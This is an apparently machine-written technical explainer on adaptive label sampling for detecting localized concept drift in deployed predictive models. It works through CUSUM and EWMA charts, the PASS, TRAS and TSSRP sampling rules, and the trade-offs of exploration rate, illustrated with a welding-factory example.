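# Adaptive sampling for monitoring deployed predictive models under drift

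## Monitoring a model when labels are scarce

When monitoring predictive models, adaptive sampling means using the results of earlier checks to choose which new cases to check next. A predictive model is a function fitted to past data that turns measurements of a case into a forecast, such as tomorrow's electricity price or the strength of a machined part. After deployment, the function usually stays fixed while the process behind the data keeps changing, so its owners must keep checking whether the forecasts are still accurate. The direct way is to compare them with the true outcomes, called labels. Obtaining labels requires money, time or an expert's attention, so a monitoring team can usually get them for only a small fraction of cases.

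A model can also fail in one region of its input space, the range of all input combinations it may receive, while its average error barely changes. A team with few labels must therefore divide them between the regions that already look suspect and the rest of the space. The share that goes to the rest is the exploration rate, and choosing it is the main design question in such a system.

A factory that joins sheet metal on a row of welding machines might use a model to predict the strength of each weld from the current, pressure, sheet thickness and machine number, which sensors record for every weld. The true strength can be measured only by tearing the weld apart in a laboratory, so the factory tests twenty of the several thousand welds it makes each day. In other industries, getting a label can require manual inspection, costly experiments or intrusive treatments, as Pyeon, Cacciarelli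 and Paynabar (2025) note in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*.

### Kinds of drift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes. For example, the factory takes more orders in thick sheet, but a weld at given settings and sheet thickness is as strong as before. Under concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome y, P(y|x), changes, such as when a supplier alters the steel and the same settings and sheet thickness now give weaker welds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, and "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs. Pyeon and colleagues use "concept drift" in the narrower sense of a change in P(y|x), which is the kind of change that makes labels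 necessary.

Covariate shift is fairly easy to detect because software can compare this month's inputs with last month's without labels. Pure concept drift does not change the distribution of the inputs. A fixed model's predictions and confidence scores depend only on the inputs, so their distribution does not change either, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the drift.

Concept drift is global when it changes the relation between inputs and outcome across the whole input space, as when the new steel goes into every part. It is localized when the change stays within one region, as when a single machine develops a fault. The affected share, π, is the fraction of the input space that the region covers. The drift size, Δ, is the shift in the outcome inside the region, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the ordinary noise. Suppose that π is 1% and Δ is 2, that the model was accurate before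 the drift, and that cases are spread evenly over the input space. Inside the region, the mean squared error rises fivefold, from σ² to σ² + (2σ)². Over all cases, it rises only 4%, from σ² to 1.04σ², which most people would attribute to chance.

Drift localization is the task of finding the affected region. It is awkward in theory as well as in practice because the usual definition of drift requires the distribution to change but doesn't specify where, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) observes. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) reports that detectors relying on the overall error rate also often raise many false alarms, and that the field needs detectors that can pinpoint the affected class or segment.

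Drift also differs in speed. Its width is the time between its start and its completion. Abrupt drift has a width of zero, as when someone fits the wrong electrode overnight and the next morning's welds are weak. Incremental drift has a positive width and passes through intermediate states, for example when an electrode wears down over a month. In the simulations of Pyeon and colleagues, the abrupt change comes at step 30, while the incremental one builds up between steps 30 and 60, so its early evidence is weaker. Other patterns include recurrent drift, in which an old relation returns after an absence (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026).

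### Labels in practice

Two reviews by overlapping teams give some idea of how practitioners cope with missing labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources, 57 of them "gray" literature such as vendors' websites. Fifteen sources report missing labels as a problem and eight address it, largely with proxy measures for the true outcomes. How far these proxies can be trusted remains an open question. Some labels arrive late and others never arrive, sometimes because somebody acted on the prediction. For example, if engineers service a machine after a forecast of failure, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Concept drift was the least monitored property, with two sources.

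*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, the earlier review (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), drew on 136 studies. Label scarcity is a motive in 8% of the gray literature and 3% of the formal literature, and the formal share may be lower because academic work often assumes that labels are available. Nearly half of the studies monitor without any labels, and only two state monitoring with a limited number of labels as a goal. These counts probably understate the research, since the review left out papers that only present a drift-detection method. Concept drift is also more prominent in this review than in the later one, which looked specifically at production systems, most likely because researchers study concept drift a good deal but few organisations monitor it in live use.

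### The monitoring loop

When a team can obtain some labels, monitoring repeats in discrete time steps. In the set-up of Pyeon and colleagues, each step begins with a large batch of inputs whose outcomes are still unknown. The sampling policy, the rule for choosing observations, picks M of them, where M is the label budget. The team then obtains the M true outcomes; in the factory, it sends twenty welds to the laboratory. Subtracting the model's prediction from each outcome gives a residual. The monitor summarizes the step's residuals as a number, combines it with the evidence from earlier steps, and compares the resulting statistic with an alarm threshold, b. If the statistic exceeds b, engineers look for the cause and may retrain the model. Otherwise, the team adds the new labels to the stored ones and the next step begins.

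An adaptive policy uses the stored residuals to choose the next M observations. Because it selects places where problems seem likely, the residuals it collects are not a representative sample of all residuals. Both the alarm statistic and any estimate of average accuracy must account for this bias.

Two averages, called average run lengths (ARLs) in industrial quality control, describe how well such a loop performs. The average time to false alarm, ARL0, is the mean number of steps until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay, ARL1, is the mean number of steps from a real change to the alarm. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) defines the delay more strictly, as the largest expected value of τ − ν over all change times ν, where τ is the time of the alarm and the expectation is conditional on the alarm coming after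 the change. Simulation studies tend to fix one change time and average over repeated runs, so their delays may be shorter than this worst case.

A detection delay should be read alongside the ARL0. A monitor that raises an alarm at every step catches every change immediately, but its ARL0 is one step, so it raises too many false alarms to be useful. Kartzman and colleagues therefore state the goal as the smallest delay among procedures whose ARL0 meets a chosen minimum. Pyeon and colleagues give 200 to 370 steps as an example of the usual targets, and they calibrated every method in their comparison to 200. An ARL0 of 200 allows, on average, one false alarm about every six and a half months if a step is a day, or about every eight days if a step is an hour.

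### Two ways of accumulating evidence

When a shift is small, no single observation settles the matter, and quality engineers have long used statistics that add up evidence over time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, goes back to E. S. Page in 1954. Let zₜ be the observation at step t, minus its normal mean and divided by its normal standard deviation. For an upward shift the statistic is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0, with an alarm when Cₜ > b.

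The constant k pulls the sum downward while nothing is wrong, and the reset to zero prevents earlier normal observations from delaying the detection of a new shift. The best choice for detecting a shift of δ standard deviations is k = δ/2, because for normally distributed data zₜ − δ/2 is proportional to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is after the shift divided by how probable it was before. The university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) cite a proof by Moustakides that this CUSUM has the shortest ARL1 of all charts with the same ARL0. The result applies when observations are independent and the shift is the size the chart was tuned to detect.

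The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit to Roberts in 1959, replaces the sum with a fading average:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0.

The newest observation has weight λ and the weights of older ones shrink geometrically. Values of λ between 0.15 and 0.25 are typical.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies the CUSUM and the EWMA to the same short series, whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh observation. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and b = 5. The EWMA has λ = 0.2 and an upper threshold of about 0.98 standard deviations.

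| Observation | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (last before the change) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.98 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.34 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 1.12 |

At observation 8 the CUSUM is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59, and the EWMA is 0.2 × 1.95 + 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.54. The EWMA crosses its threshold at observation 10 and the CUSUM at observation 12. No value in the series lies three standard deviations from the mean, so the classic rule, which tests each observation separately, raises no alarm. The EWMA's lead of two observations is due to chance, because the two charts perform equally well on average with these settings. When set to detect falls as well as rises, both have an ARL0 of about 465 and take an average of 10.4 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

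The same chart can show how much a delay depends on ARL0. For a CUSUM that watches for rises only, with k = 0.5, Bourazas lists thresholds of 2.225, 3.502 and 5.071 for an ARL0 of 50, 200 and 1,000. An approximation by Siegmund, also in the slides, reduces for a shift of one standard deviation to

ARL1 ≈ 2(b + 0.166 + e^−(b + 1.166)),

which gives delays of 4.8, 7.4 and 10.5 observations. Anyone who advertised a delay of 4.8 against a rival's 10.5 would have shown nothing, since both figures can come from one chart at two settings. On the other hand, false alarms become twenty times rarer for little more than a doubling of the delay, so a strict ARL0 is less expensive than it may sound.

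All these figures assume independent observations. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations cuts the ARL0 from a nominal 200 to an actual 38. A team that copies its threshold from a table can thus get five times as many false alarms as it planned for. It is safer to calibrate the threshold by simulation on data that resemble the real stream.

### Twenty labels and one percent of the space

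Neither statistic can detect drift that the sampled labels don't reflect. In their main simulations, Pyeon and colleagues set M, the number of labels per step, to 20 and let the drift affect 1% of the input space. If a policy draws the 20 labels uniformly over that space, an average of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 fall in the affected region at each step, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. On the other 82% of steps, the labels contain no evidence of the drift. The policy would need 299 labels per step to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the region at each step.

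Averaging the 20 residuals does not help, because a drift of one standard deviation (σ) moves their expected mean by only 0.01σ, while the mean has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or 0.22σ, from step to step. If all 20 labels come from inside the region, the mean moves by a full σ, about four and a half times its standard deviation. A simple threshold on that mean, set for an ARL0 of 200 steps, would then detect the change at the first step about 97% of the time.

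These odds assume uniform sampling over the input space. Random sampling from the traffic (the cases that actually arrive) favours busy regions. If the faulty welding machine makes 5% of all welds, a random daily sample of twenty will include one of its welds on average. If it makes one weld in a thousand, the laboratory will see one about every fifty days.

Once a few residuals in a region look too large, a policy can send most of the next labels there, which is called exploitation, so that the team quickly learns whether the drift is real. The policy also needs exploration, which means spending labels on the rest of the space, because a region comes under suspicion only after a label has fallen in it. The exploration rate ε is the fraction of labels spent this way. If exploration labels fall uniformly at random and ε = 1, all 20 labels in each step explore, and the first label in a newly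 drifting 1% region takes an average of 5.5 steps to arrive. The average wait rises to 10.5 steps with ε = 0.5, and to about 25 with ε = 0.2, which leaves four labels per step for exploration. With ε = 0, the drifting region may never receive a label if the policy keeps sampling a different region.

Even one label from a drifted region may not be enough to detect the change. A residual that drift has shifted by one standard deviation looks much like ordinary noise, so a policy may leave the region unsampled until exploration happens to return. The largest residuals elsewhere may also be noise, in which case exploiting them reveals no drift. A low exploration rate shortens the detection delay for a change that existing labels already reflect but lengthens it for every other change, and nobody can tell which case applies when choosing the next twenty labels.

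## Aiming labels at suspect regions

A large residual is the most direct sign that a model has gone wrong in some region. A sampling policy must use a few hundred past residuals to choose the next ten or twenty cases to label. It can sample near past cases with large residuals, which suits a continuous input space, or keep a running statistic for each of a fixed set of streams. Uncertainty sampling, which labels the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, is a poor substitute because a fixed model's confidence does not change in response to concept drift.

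### Sampling near past errors

The Probabilistic Adaptive Sampling Strategy (PASS) of Pyeon and colleagues uses past labels to decide where to sample next. At each step, it allocates (1 − ε)M of its M labels, rounded down, to exploitation and the rest to an exploration rule that favours places it has not sampled recently. With M = 20 and ε = 0.5, exploitation and exploration get ten labels each.

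The exploitation part starts with every label the team has, including those used to fit the model. Label i has residual eᵢ and weight wᵢ = eᵢ², and its selection probability πᵢ is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A label with a residual of 3 is therefore nine times as likely to be selected as one with a residual of 1.

PASS draws from these probabilities by inverse transform sampling. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments, one of length πᵢ for each label, and draws a uniform random number. The input of the label whose segment contains that number becomes an anchor. For example, three labels with squared residuals of 1, 4 and 5 get segments of length 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so a random number of 0.37 selects the second label. PASS makes one draw for each exploitation label and can select the same anchor several times in a step.

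PASS adds normal noise with standard deviation h to every coordinate of the anchor, keeps the result within the valid domain, and measures the outcome at the new point. Measuring at the anchor again would reveal little about its surroundings.

If h is too large, the new points scatter into healthy regions, and if it is too small, they cluster too tightly around the anchor. Pyeon and colleagues suggest starting at half the width of the smallest drift region that matters in practice, or using a standard bandwidth formula if that width is unknown. Inputs on different scales need rescaling or a separate h for each axis.

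The width can also shrink over time, according to hₜ = max(h_min, ρhₜ₋₁) with ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.95, it halves about every 14 steps. The width shrinks regardless of the evidence, so it may already have reached its minimum when a late drift begins. The simulations held h constant, so the shrinking version is untested.

### The chance of landing in the drifted region

Pyeon and colleagues prove a lower bound, their Proposition 1, on the chance that an exploitation draw lands in the drifted region R. Let rᵢ be the distance from anchor i to the nearest point outside R, and let Z be a vector of independent standard normal variables, one per input dimension. Then

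P(draw lands in R) ≥ p, where p = Σᵢ πᵢ P(‖Z‖ ≤ rᵢ/h).

If the noise moves the point by less than rᵢ, the point stays in the region. With (1 − ε)M independent draws, the chance of at least one hit is at least 1 − (1 − p)^((1 − ε)M).

An anchor outside R has rᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so the bound is positive only if some label inside R has weight. That label has to come from exploration or luck, but it can predate the drift. If R covers 1% of the input space, 600 evenly spread labels include about six from inside it, with ordinary residuals and about 1% of the total weight. The bound is then positive from the first step, but p is below 1%, the hit rate of uniform sampling. Exploitation beats uniform sampling only when drifted residuals add to the weight in R.

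The number of inputs also matters a great deal. If the region is a cube and h is set to half its width, as Pyeon and colleagues suggest, a new point drawn from an anchor at the exact centre stays inside along any one axis with probability 68%. The probability that it stays inside the region is 47% in two dimensions and 5% in eight. If the region covers 1% of the space, even a draw from a perfectly placed anchor in eight dimensions is only about five times as likely to land in it as a uniform draw. Halving h raises the probabilities to 91% in two dimensions and 69% in eight, so the suggested starting width looks too large for models with many inputs.

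### How much weight one drifted label carries

Exploitation depends on feedback. A drifted label leads the sampler to draw more labels nearby, some of which have also drifted, and these lead to further draws. To gauge the initial strength of this feedback, suppose that drift begins after 30 steps of 20 labels each, that the model is accurate until then, and that the noise has variance 1. If we ignore the sample used for fitting, the sampler has collected 600 clean labels by the time drift begins, each with an expected squared residual of 1.

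Exploration now adds one label from a region with Δ = 3. Its expected squared residual is 1 + 3² = 10, so it carries 10/610, or 1.6%, of the total weight. The chance that ten draws select it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0164)¹⁰, about 15%. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker drift, a longer history and a cluster of ten drifted labels, with each weight set to its expected value.

| Clean labels | Δ | Weight share of one drifted label | Chance that ten draws select it | Weight share of ten drifted labels | Chance that ten draws select any |
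|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 1.6% | 15% | 14% | 79% |
| 600 | 1 | 0.33% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.0020% | 0.020% | 0.020% | 0.20% |

When Δ is 3 and the history is short, the first drifted label stands out, because only about one clean label in 600 has a squared residual above 10 by chance. When Δ is 1, the drifted label has an expected squared residual of 2, and about 94 of the 600 clean labels exceed that by chance. Most exploitation draws then go to regions around clean labels that happen to have large residuals.

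The last two rows show that exploitation in PASS also becomes less responsive to new evidence with each month of uneventful monitoring, because PASS as written adds every new label to the store and never discounts old ones. A monitor that labels 20 cases an hour accumulates 100,000 labels in under seven months. By then, ten draws select the first label from even a three-standard-deviation drift about once in a thousand steps. Because the simulated drifts begin at step 30, the published results do not cover this problem.

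The obvious remedy is a sliding window that keeps only the latest W labels. Each label then stays in the store for W/M steps. Each step makes (1 − ε)M draws, and each draw selects a given label with probability of about w/W, where w is the label's squared residual. The expected number of selections over the label's lifetime is therefore about (1 − ε)w. At ε = 0.5, this is five for a label with Δ = 3, one for a label with Δ = 1, and one half for an ordinary clean label. Because W cancels out, the window's length affects how soon the follow-ups happen but has little effect on how many there are. A window of 600 labels spreads them over 30 steps, and a window of 100 over five.

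A follow-up produces another drifted label only if it lands inside the region, which happens with probability g. While drifted labels are still few, each one leads to roughly (1 − ε)(1 + Δ²)g new ones. The cluster tends to grow by itself if this number is above 1, and tends to die out if it is below 1 unless exploration keeps renewing it. With g = 0.47 from the two-dimensional example, which is optimistic because most anchors lie off-centre, the number is 2.3 for Δ = 3 and 0.47 for Δ = 1. Lowering ε to 0.2 raises the second figure only to 0.75, but halving h as well brings it to about 1.5. A low exploration rate may therefore not be enough to make the cluster grow by itself under weak drift if the follow-up points scatter too widely.

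Exponential forgetting is a smoother alternative that multiplies every stored weight by a factor γ < 1 at each step. With 20 labels per step and γ = 29/30, the total clean weight levels off near 600. Under either method, the memory can be too short to retain evidence of drift in a small region. Ten uniform exploration labels per step yield an average of half a label from a 1% region over five steps, the span of a 100-label window, so that window will often lose one drifted label before exploration finds the next. A sensible window is long enough to hold several exploration labels from the smallest region of interest, which at that rate means at least several hundred labels in total.

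### Ranking separate streams

Some input spaces divide naturally into streams, as with a row of welding machines. Otherwise, the team can cut the space into K regions and treat each as a stream. The policy can then keep one statistic per stream and observe the M streams with the largest values. Kaibo Liu, Yajun Mei and Jianjun Shi proposed such a rule, TRAS (top-r based adaptive sampling), in 2015.

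TRAS uses a CUSUM for each stream. Let X be an observation, standardized as before, and let u be the smallest shift worth detecting. For an upward shift, the statistic of an observed stream is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + uXₜ − u²/2).

This is the earlier CUSUM with k = u/2, multiplied by u. A second statistic with the sign of X reversed detects falls, and the larger of the two determines the stream's rank. If TRAS does not observe the stream, both statistics rise by a constant c, the compensation coefficient. An unobserved stream therefore climbs the ranking until TRAS samples it, which is how TRAS explores.

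Liu (2022), in *Online monitoring of big data streams*, works through an example with five streams, two observations per step, u = 1.5 and c = 0.1. The first two readings are close to zero, so the statistics for those streams stay at 0, while those for the three unobserved streams rise to 0.1. TRAS then observes two of those three and gets readings of −2.49 and −1.83, although nothing has changed. Their statistics jump to about 2.7 and 1.7, so TRAS observes both streams again at the next step.

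This false lead is brief because each reading from a normal stream lowers a positive statistic by an average of u²/2, or 1.125, while the unobserved streams gain 0.1 per step. The higher of the two loses its lead after about two steps. In PASS, by contrast, clean follow-up labels add to the total but do not change the weight of the original label. Later in Liu's example, two streams shift by 3 and about 1.7 standard deviations. By step 150 their statistics have reached 148 and 68, while the other three have risen only to about 4.7 through compensation.

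To keep being observed, a shifted stream must gain more per step from its readings than the unobserved streams gain from compensation. For a shift of μ standard deviations, this means uμ − u²/2 > c, or μ > 0.82 in the example. Liu shows that once TRAS finds such a stream, there is a positive probability that it will observe the stream at every later step. If no shift is that large, TRAS keeps returning to every stream, provided the alarm threshold is high enough for monitoring to continue. This is good for coverage, but a shift of half a standard deviation never keeps the labels on its stream permanently.

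Xu, Mei and Shi (2025), in *Impact of compensation coefficients on active sequential change point detection*, prove that TRAS has excessively long detection delays if c exceeds I × M/(K − M). Here I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the normal and shifted distributions differ and equals u²/2 for normal data with unit variance. A rough calculation makes this limit plausible. Compensation adds c to each of K − M streams per step, while readings from M normal streams remove at most about I each. Above the limit, the statistics therefore tend to rise even when nothing has changed, so keeping false alarms rare requires a very high alarm threshold, which delays detection.

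Delays can lengthen well before that point. Zhang and Mei (2020), in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control*, simulated 100 streams with ten observations per step, an ARL0 of 1,000 and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in one stream. The limit on c in this setting is 0.125. TRAS took an average of 36 steps to detect the change with c = 0.03, 37 with c = 0.05 and 63 with c = 0.1.

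Zhang and Mei's own algorithm, TSSRP, has no such constant to tune. It is built on the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R, which adds up, over every step at which a change could have begun, how much more probable the data are with that change than without it. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio of the newest reading. Starting from R = 0, the update is

Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1)Λₜ if the policy observes the stream, and Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + 1 if it does not.

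A missing reading counts as Λ = 1, which favours neither hypothesis, and the added 1 represents one more step at which a change could have begun. Before any change, the expected value of R at step t is t for every stream, observed or not.

Unlike the constant c in TRAS, whose statistics are on a logarithmic scale, the added 1 has less effect on the logarithm as R grows. Going from R = 1 to R = 2 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.01. Waiting therefore soon changes the order of streams with little evidence, but hardly affects a stream already under strong suspicion.

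TSSRP also uses Thompson sampling, a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The gambler draws a random value from the current probability distribution of each machine's payout and plays the machine with the highest draw, and so sometimes plays a machine he knows little about. At every step, TSSRP draws a random starting value for each stream, computes what R would be if it had started there instead of at zero, and observes the M streams with the largest results. In effect, this ranks the streams by random draws from the posterior probability that each has changed.

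If the starting values are uniform between 0 and 1, a draw is worth at most one extra step of waiting, so the draws mostly settle near-ties, and most of the exploration comes from the added 1s. In the simulation with one shifted stream, TSSRP took 18.8 steps to detect the shift with these draws and 19.4 without them, a difference within the sampling error. But when the true shift was 2 and the algorithm was still tuned to 1.5, the draws cut the delay from 12.8 steps to 8.6, and it is hard to see why they should matter more for a larger shift. Using prior knowledge to give higher starting values to ten streams, including the shifted one, cut the delay to about 12 steps in the first case and 7 in the second.

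All these delays are much shorter than those of TRAS. But the change came at the first step, so the comparison does not show how the two rules perform after a long period without change, which is the usual situation for a deployed model.

Zhang and Mei also recorded how often TSSRP observed each variable in a simulated hot-forming process, where it observed two of the five variables at each step. In normal operation, it observed each variable about 40% of the time, as random sampling would. When two variables changed at the start, it observed those two 72% and 61% of the time, and the other three about 23% of the time each. TSSRP's exploration rate depends on the evidence, whereas in PASS the team sets it in advance.

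### Large residuals without drift

Both stream rules depend on an adequate description of ordinary behaviour. TRAS assumes normally distributed data, and in Liu's simulations it was slower than random sampling of streams when the data were exponential, and so strongly skewed. With six streams, two observations per step, a shift of 1 and an ARL0 of 370, TRAS had a delay of 17.6 steps on normal data, against 41.5 for random sampling. On exponential data, the delays were 30.2 steps for TRAS and 25.0 for random sampling. The random sampler used a chart based on ranks instead of normal likelihoods, so the reversal reflects the alarm statistic as well as the choice of streams.

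PASS needs no such distribution for its exploitation, but its squared residuals mix drift with ordinary noise. Suppose that welds in very thick sheet, 1% of the input space, have always had three times the noise standard deviation of the rest. Their expected squared residual is nine times as large, the same as if they had ordinary noise and had drifted by 2.8 standard deviations. With evenly spread labels, they account for 8.3% of the weight, so about one exploitation draw in twelve selects an anchor there even without drift, and each new label there adds another large weight.

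Regions that the model has always fitted badly cause a similar problem. A constant error of two standard deviations gives the same expected squared residual as a drift of Δ = 2. PASS starts with the residuals of the fitting sample, so its weights include this error from the first day. The team may well want to fix the error, but it is not drift, and labels used to confirm it leave fewer for detecting a change.

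Standardizing the residuals would deal with both problems. The policy would subtract the usual residual at that place, divide by the usual noise there, and then square the result. TRAS does the equivalent for each stream. In a continuous input space, the team has to estimate both quantities from data that predate the drift. Held-out cases are preferable because a flexible model's residuals on its training data tend to be too small.

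Squaring the residuals also discards their sign, which helps distinguish a shift from noise. Noise produces errors in both directions, while a shift pushes them all the same way. Ten labels from a region with Δ = 1 have an expected mean residual of 1, about 3.2 times its standard error. Their squared residuals have an expected sum of 20, only 2.2 standard deviations above the 10 expected without a shift. A policy that averages signed residuals over a neighbourhood would therefore detect a weak shift sooner, although it could miss a drift that raises some outcomes and lowers others nearby.

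Single outliers have a disproportionate effect. If a mistyped laboratory result creates a residual of 10, its squared value of 100 makes up 14% of the weight in a store with 600 clean labels. That is as much as ten genuine labels from a region with Δ = 3, and ten draws have a 79% chance of including the error. Clean results nearby do not lower its own weight, however many there are. Capping the squared residuals at 9 would cut the share to 1.5%, but would also slow follow-up on severe drift. Checking the laboratory record has less of a downside, if the original sheet still exists.

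The last difficulty is that a monitoring team can label only inputs from the current batch, but the exploitation algorithm in PASS generates new points around the anchors without restricting them to that batch. This is harmless in a simulation, where a test function has a value everywhere, but in the factory there may be no weld with exactly the current, pressure and thickness that the algorithm proposes.

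A practical version would choose the nearest unlabelled case in the batch, or score every available case by its closeness to the high-weight anchors and sample in proportion to the scores. Both methods can only select cases that occurred. If a suspect machine makes one weld in a thousand and the factory makes 5,000 a day, the policy can request at most five of that machine's welds a day, however large their residuals. The factory could weld test pieces at the generated settings, but every label would need machine time and material as well as laboratory work.

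## Covering the rest of the input space

The idea of reserving some labels for random checks comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases a model learns from. Most such algorithms use uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases the model is least certain about. For a classifier, these lie near the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) warned in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* that labeling only these cases can miss changes farther from the boundary.

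Suppose the factory's classifier sorts welds into sound and weak, and is very confident about thin sheet, where welds have always been sound. If a new coating makes those welds weak, the classifier still predicts that they are sound, with the same confidence. The rule requests no labels for thin sheet, so nothing corrects the classifier and the error can last indefinitely.

### Random labels in active learning

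Zliobaite and colleagues start with a rule that labels a case when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The threshold falls slightly after each labelled case and rises slightly after each unlabelled one, which spreads the labels over time. The rule still picks only the least certain cases, so they add randomness to it in two ways.

Their randomized strategy multiplies the threshold by a new random number, with a mean of 1, for every case. Any case can then get a label, though those with the highest confidence rarely do. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and the random number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a case with a confidence of 0.6 has a 76% chance of getting a label, a case at 0.8 has a 24% chance, and a case at 0.99 has a 1.9% chance.

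Their split strategy instead sends each arriving case at random to one of two parts of the stream. The algorithm labels cases at random in one part and applies the uncertainty threshold in the other. Both parts train the classifier, but only the random part feeds the change detector, according to De Rosa's *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016). In scikit-activeml's implementation, *skactiveml.stream.Split*, the parameter v sets the random share, much as ε does.

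The detector should use only the randomly chosen cases because classifiers make more errors on uncertain ones. The error rate among cases chosen for their uncertainty can therefore rise or fall with the threshold even if the process has not changed. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a proposal by Krawczyk and colleagues to run an error-based drift detector on the few labels that the active learner collects. Such a detector has this problem whenever uncertainty guides the choice of labels.

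In a later article, *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (2014), Zliobaite and colleagues report that their strategies reacted well to unexpected changes anywhere in the input space. De Rosa later compared these strategies with his own labelling rule, using decision trees, and found his rule more robust. He criticised the older strategies for relying on a leaf's estimated class probabilities without considering how many labels support them. A leaf with three sound welds and no weak ones can get the same confidence as a leaf with 3,000 sound welds and no weak ones. De Rosa's rule considers the number of labels, but it also keeps labelling cases from confident leaves at a very low rate.

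These studies all aimed to produce an accurate classifier that keeps learning, so their results do not show how quickly a monitor would detect drift in a fixed model. However, exploitation in PASS can also miss drift in regions where past residuals were small. PASS's exploration labels serve the same purpose as the random labels in these studies, but PASS chooses them by a different rule.

### Last-visit times in PASS

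Pyeon and colleagues divide each axis of the input space into equal bins, which creates a grid G of |G| cells. For each cell that has received a label, PASS stores the step of the latest one, τ. Exploration runs after exploitation in every step, so that the exploitation labels have already updated these times. PASS then repeats the following procedure until it has its quota of exploration labels:

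1. It draws a candidate cell uniformly at random from the whole grid.
2. It accepts the cell with probability p = min((t − τ)/min(t, |G|), 1), where t is the current step. If it rejects the cell, it draws another.
3. It draws a point uniformly at random inside the accepted cell, requests the label there and sets τ to t.

At step 1,000 on a grid of 400 cells, PASS accepts a cell last visited at step 980 with probability 20/400, or 5%, and a cell last visited at step 960 with probability 10%. It always accepts a cell it has never visited, because it sets τ, the step of the last visit, to 0 when there is none. A cell already labeled in the current step has probability 0 until the next step.

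The denominator is the same for every cell, so it affects how many candidates PASS rejects but not which cells it favours, as long as no cell has reached the maximum of 1. Each cell's chance of being next is then proportional to the time since its last label, regardless of how many earlier labels it has. This is sensible under drift, because a thousand labels from last year do not show whether the model still works in that cell today.

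To estimate the benefit roughly, suppose that PASS spends ten labels per step on exploration over 400 cells, ignoring the visits from exploitation. Each cell then gets a label every 40 steps on average, as under uniform sampling, but at more regular intervals. About 4% of the gaps exceed 80 steps, compared with 13.5% under uniform sampling. After a change confined to one cell, the average wait for the first label there falls from 40 steps to about 25. Reaching every cell at least once takes about 100 steps instead of about 260.

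Recency helps most when drift is small enough to fit inside a single cell, and it helps less when the region is larger. For example, drift in 1% of a two-dimensional space covers the equivalent of four cells, and the average wait to hit one of them falls only from about ten steps to about eight and a half.

### How long full coverage takes

Pyeon and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 2, that exploration cannot neglect any cell for ever. Take a cell last visited at step t₀. As long as it receives no label, its acceptance probability never falls, and from step t₀ + |G| onwards it equals 1. PASS draws at least mₑ candidates in every step, where mₑ is the number of exploration labels, so the chance that the cell is among them is at least

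α = 1 − (1 − 1/|G|)^mₑ.

This chance is positive and the same in every step, so its sum over all future steps is infinite. Since draws in different steps are independent, the second Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that PASS draws the cell infinitely often with probability 1. PASS therefore draws the cell again after its acceptance has become certain, and visits it. The grid has finitely many cells, so the result holds for all of them at once, and it requires only that ε stays above zero.

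The proposition gives no time limit, but its proof implies that the expected time between visits to a cell is at most |G| + 1/α steps. With ten exploration labels per step, that is about 440 steps for a grid of 400 cells and about 72,000 for a grid of 65,536. For a cell that PASS has never visited, acceptance is certain from the start, so the expected wait is at most 1/α steps, or about 40 on the small grid and 6,554 on the large one.

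The simulations used both grids and four test functions with two to eight inputs. The table assumes 20 labels per step and ε = 0.5, and counts only the ten exploration labels.

| Inputs | Bins per axis | Cells | Fewest steps for a full pass | Largest share of cells reached in 200 steps | Width of a 1% region along each axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 22% |
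| 5 | 6 | 7,776 | 778 | 26% | 40% |
| 8 | 4 | 65,536 | 6,554 | 3% | 56% |

With eight inputs, a full pass takes at least as long as it takes to raise about 33 false alarms at the simulations' ARL0 of 200 steps. If a step is a day, that is 18 years. PASS saves memory by storing times only for the cells it has visited, but labels are the scarce resource here.

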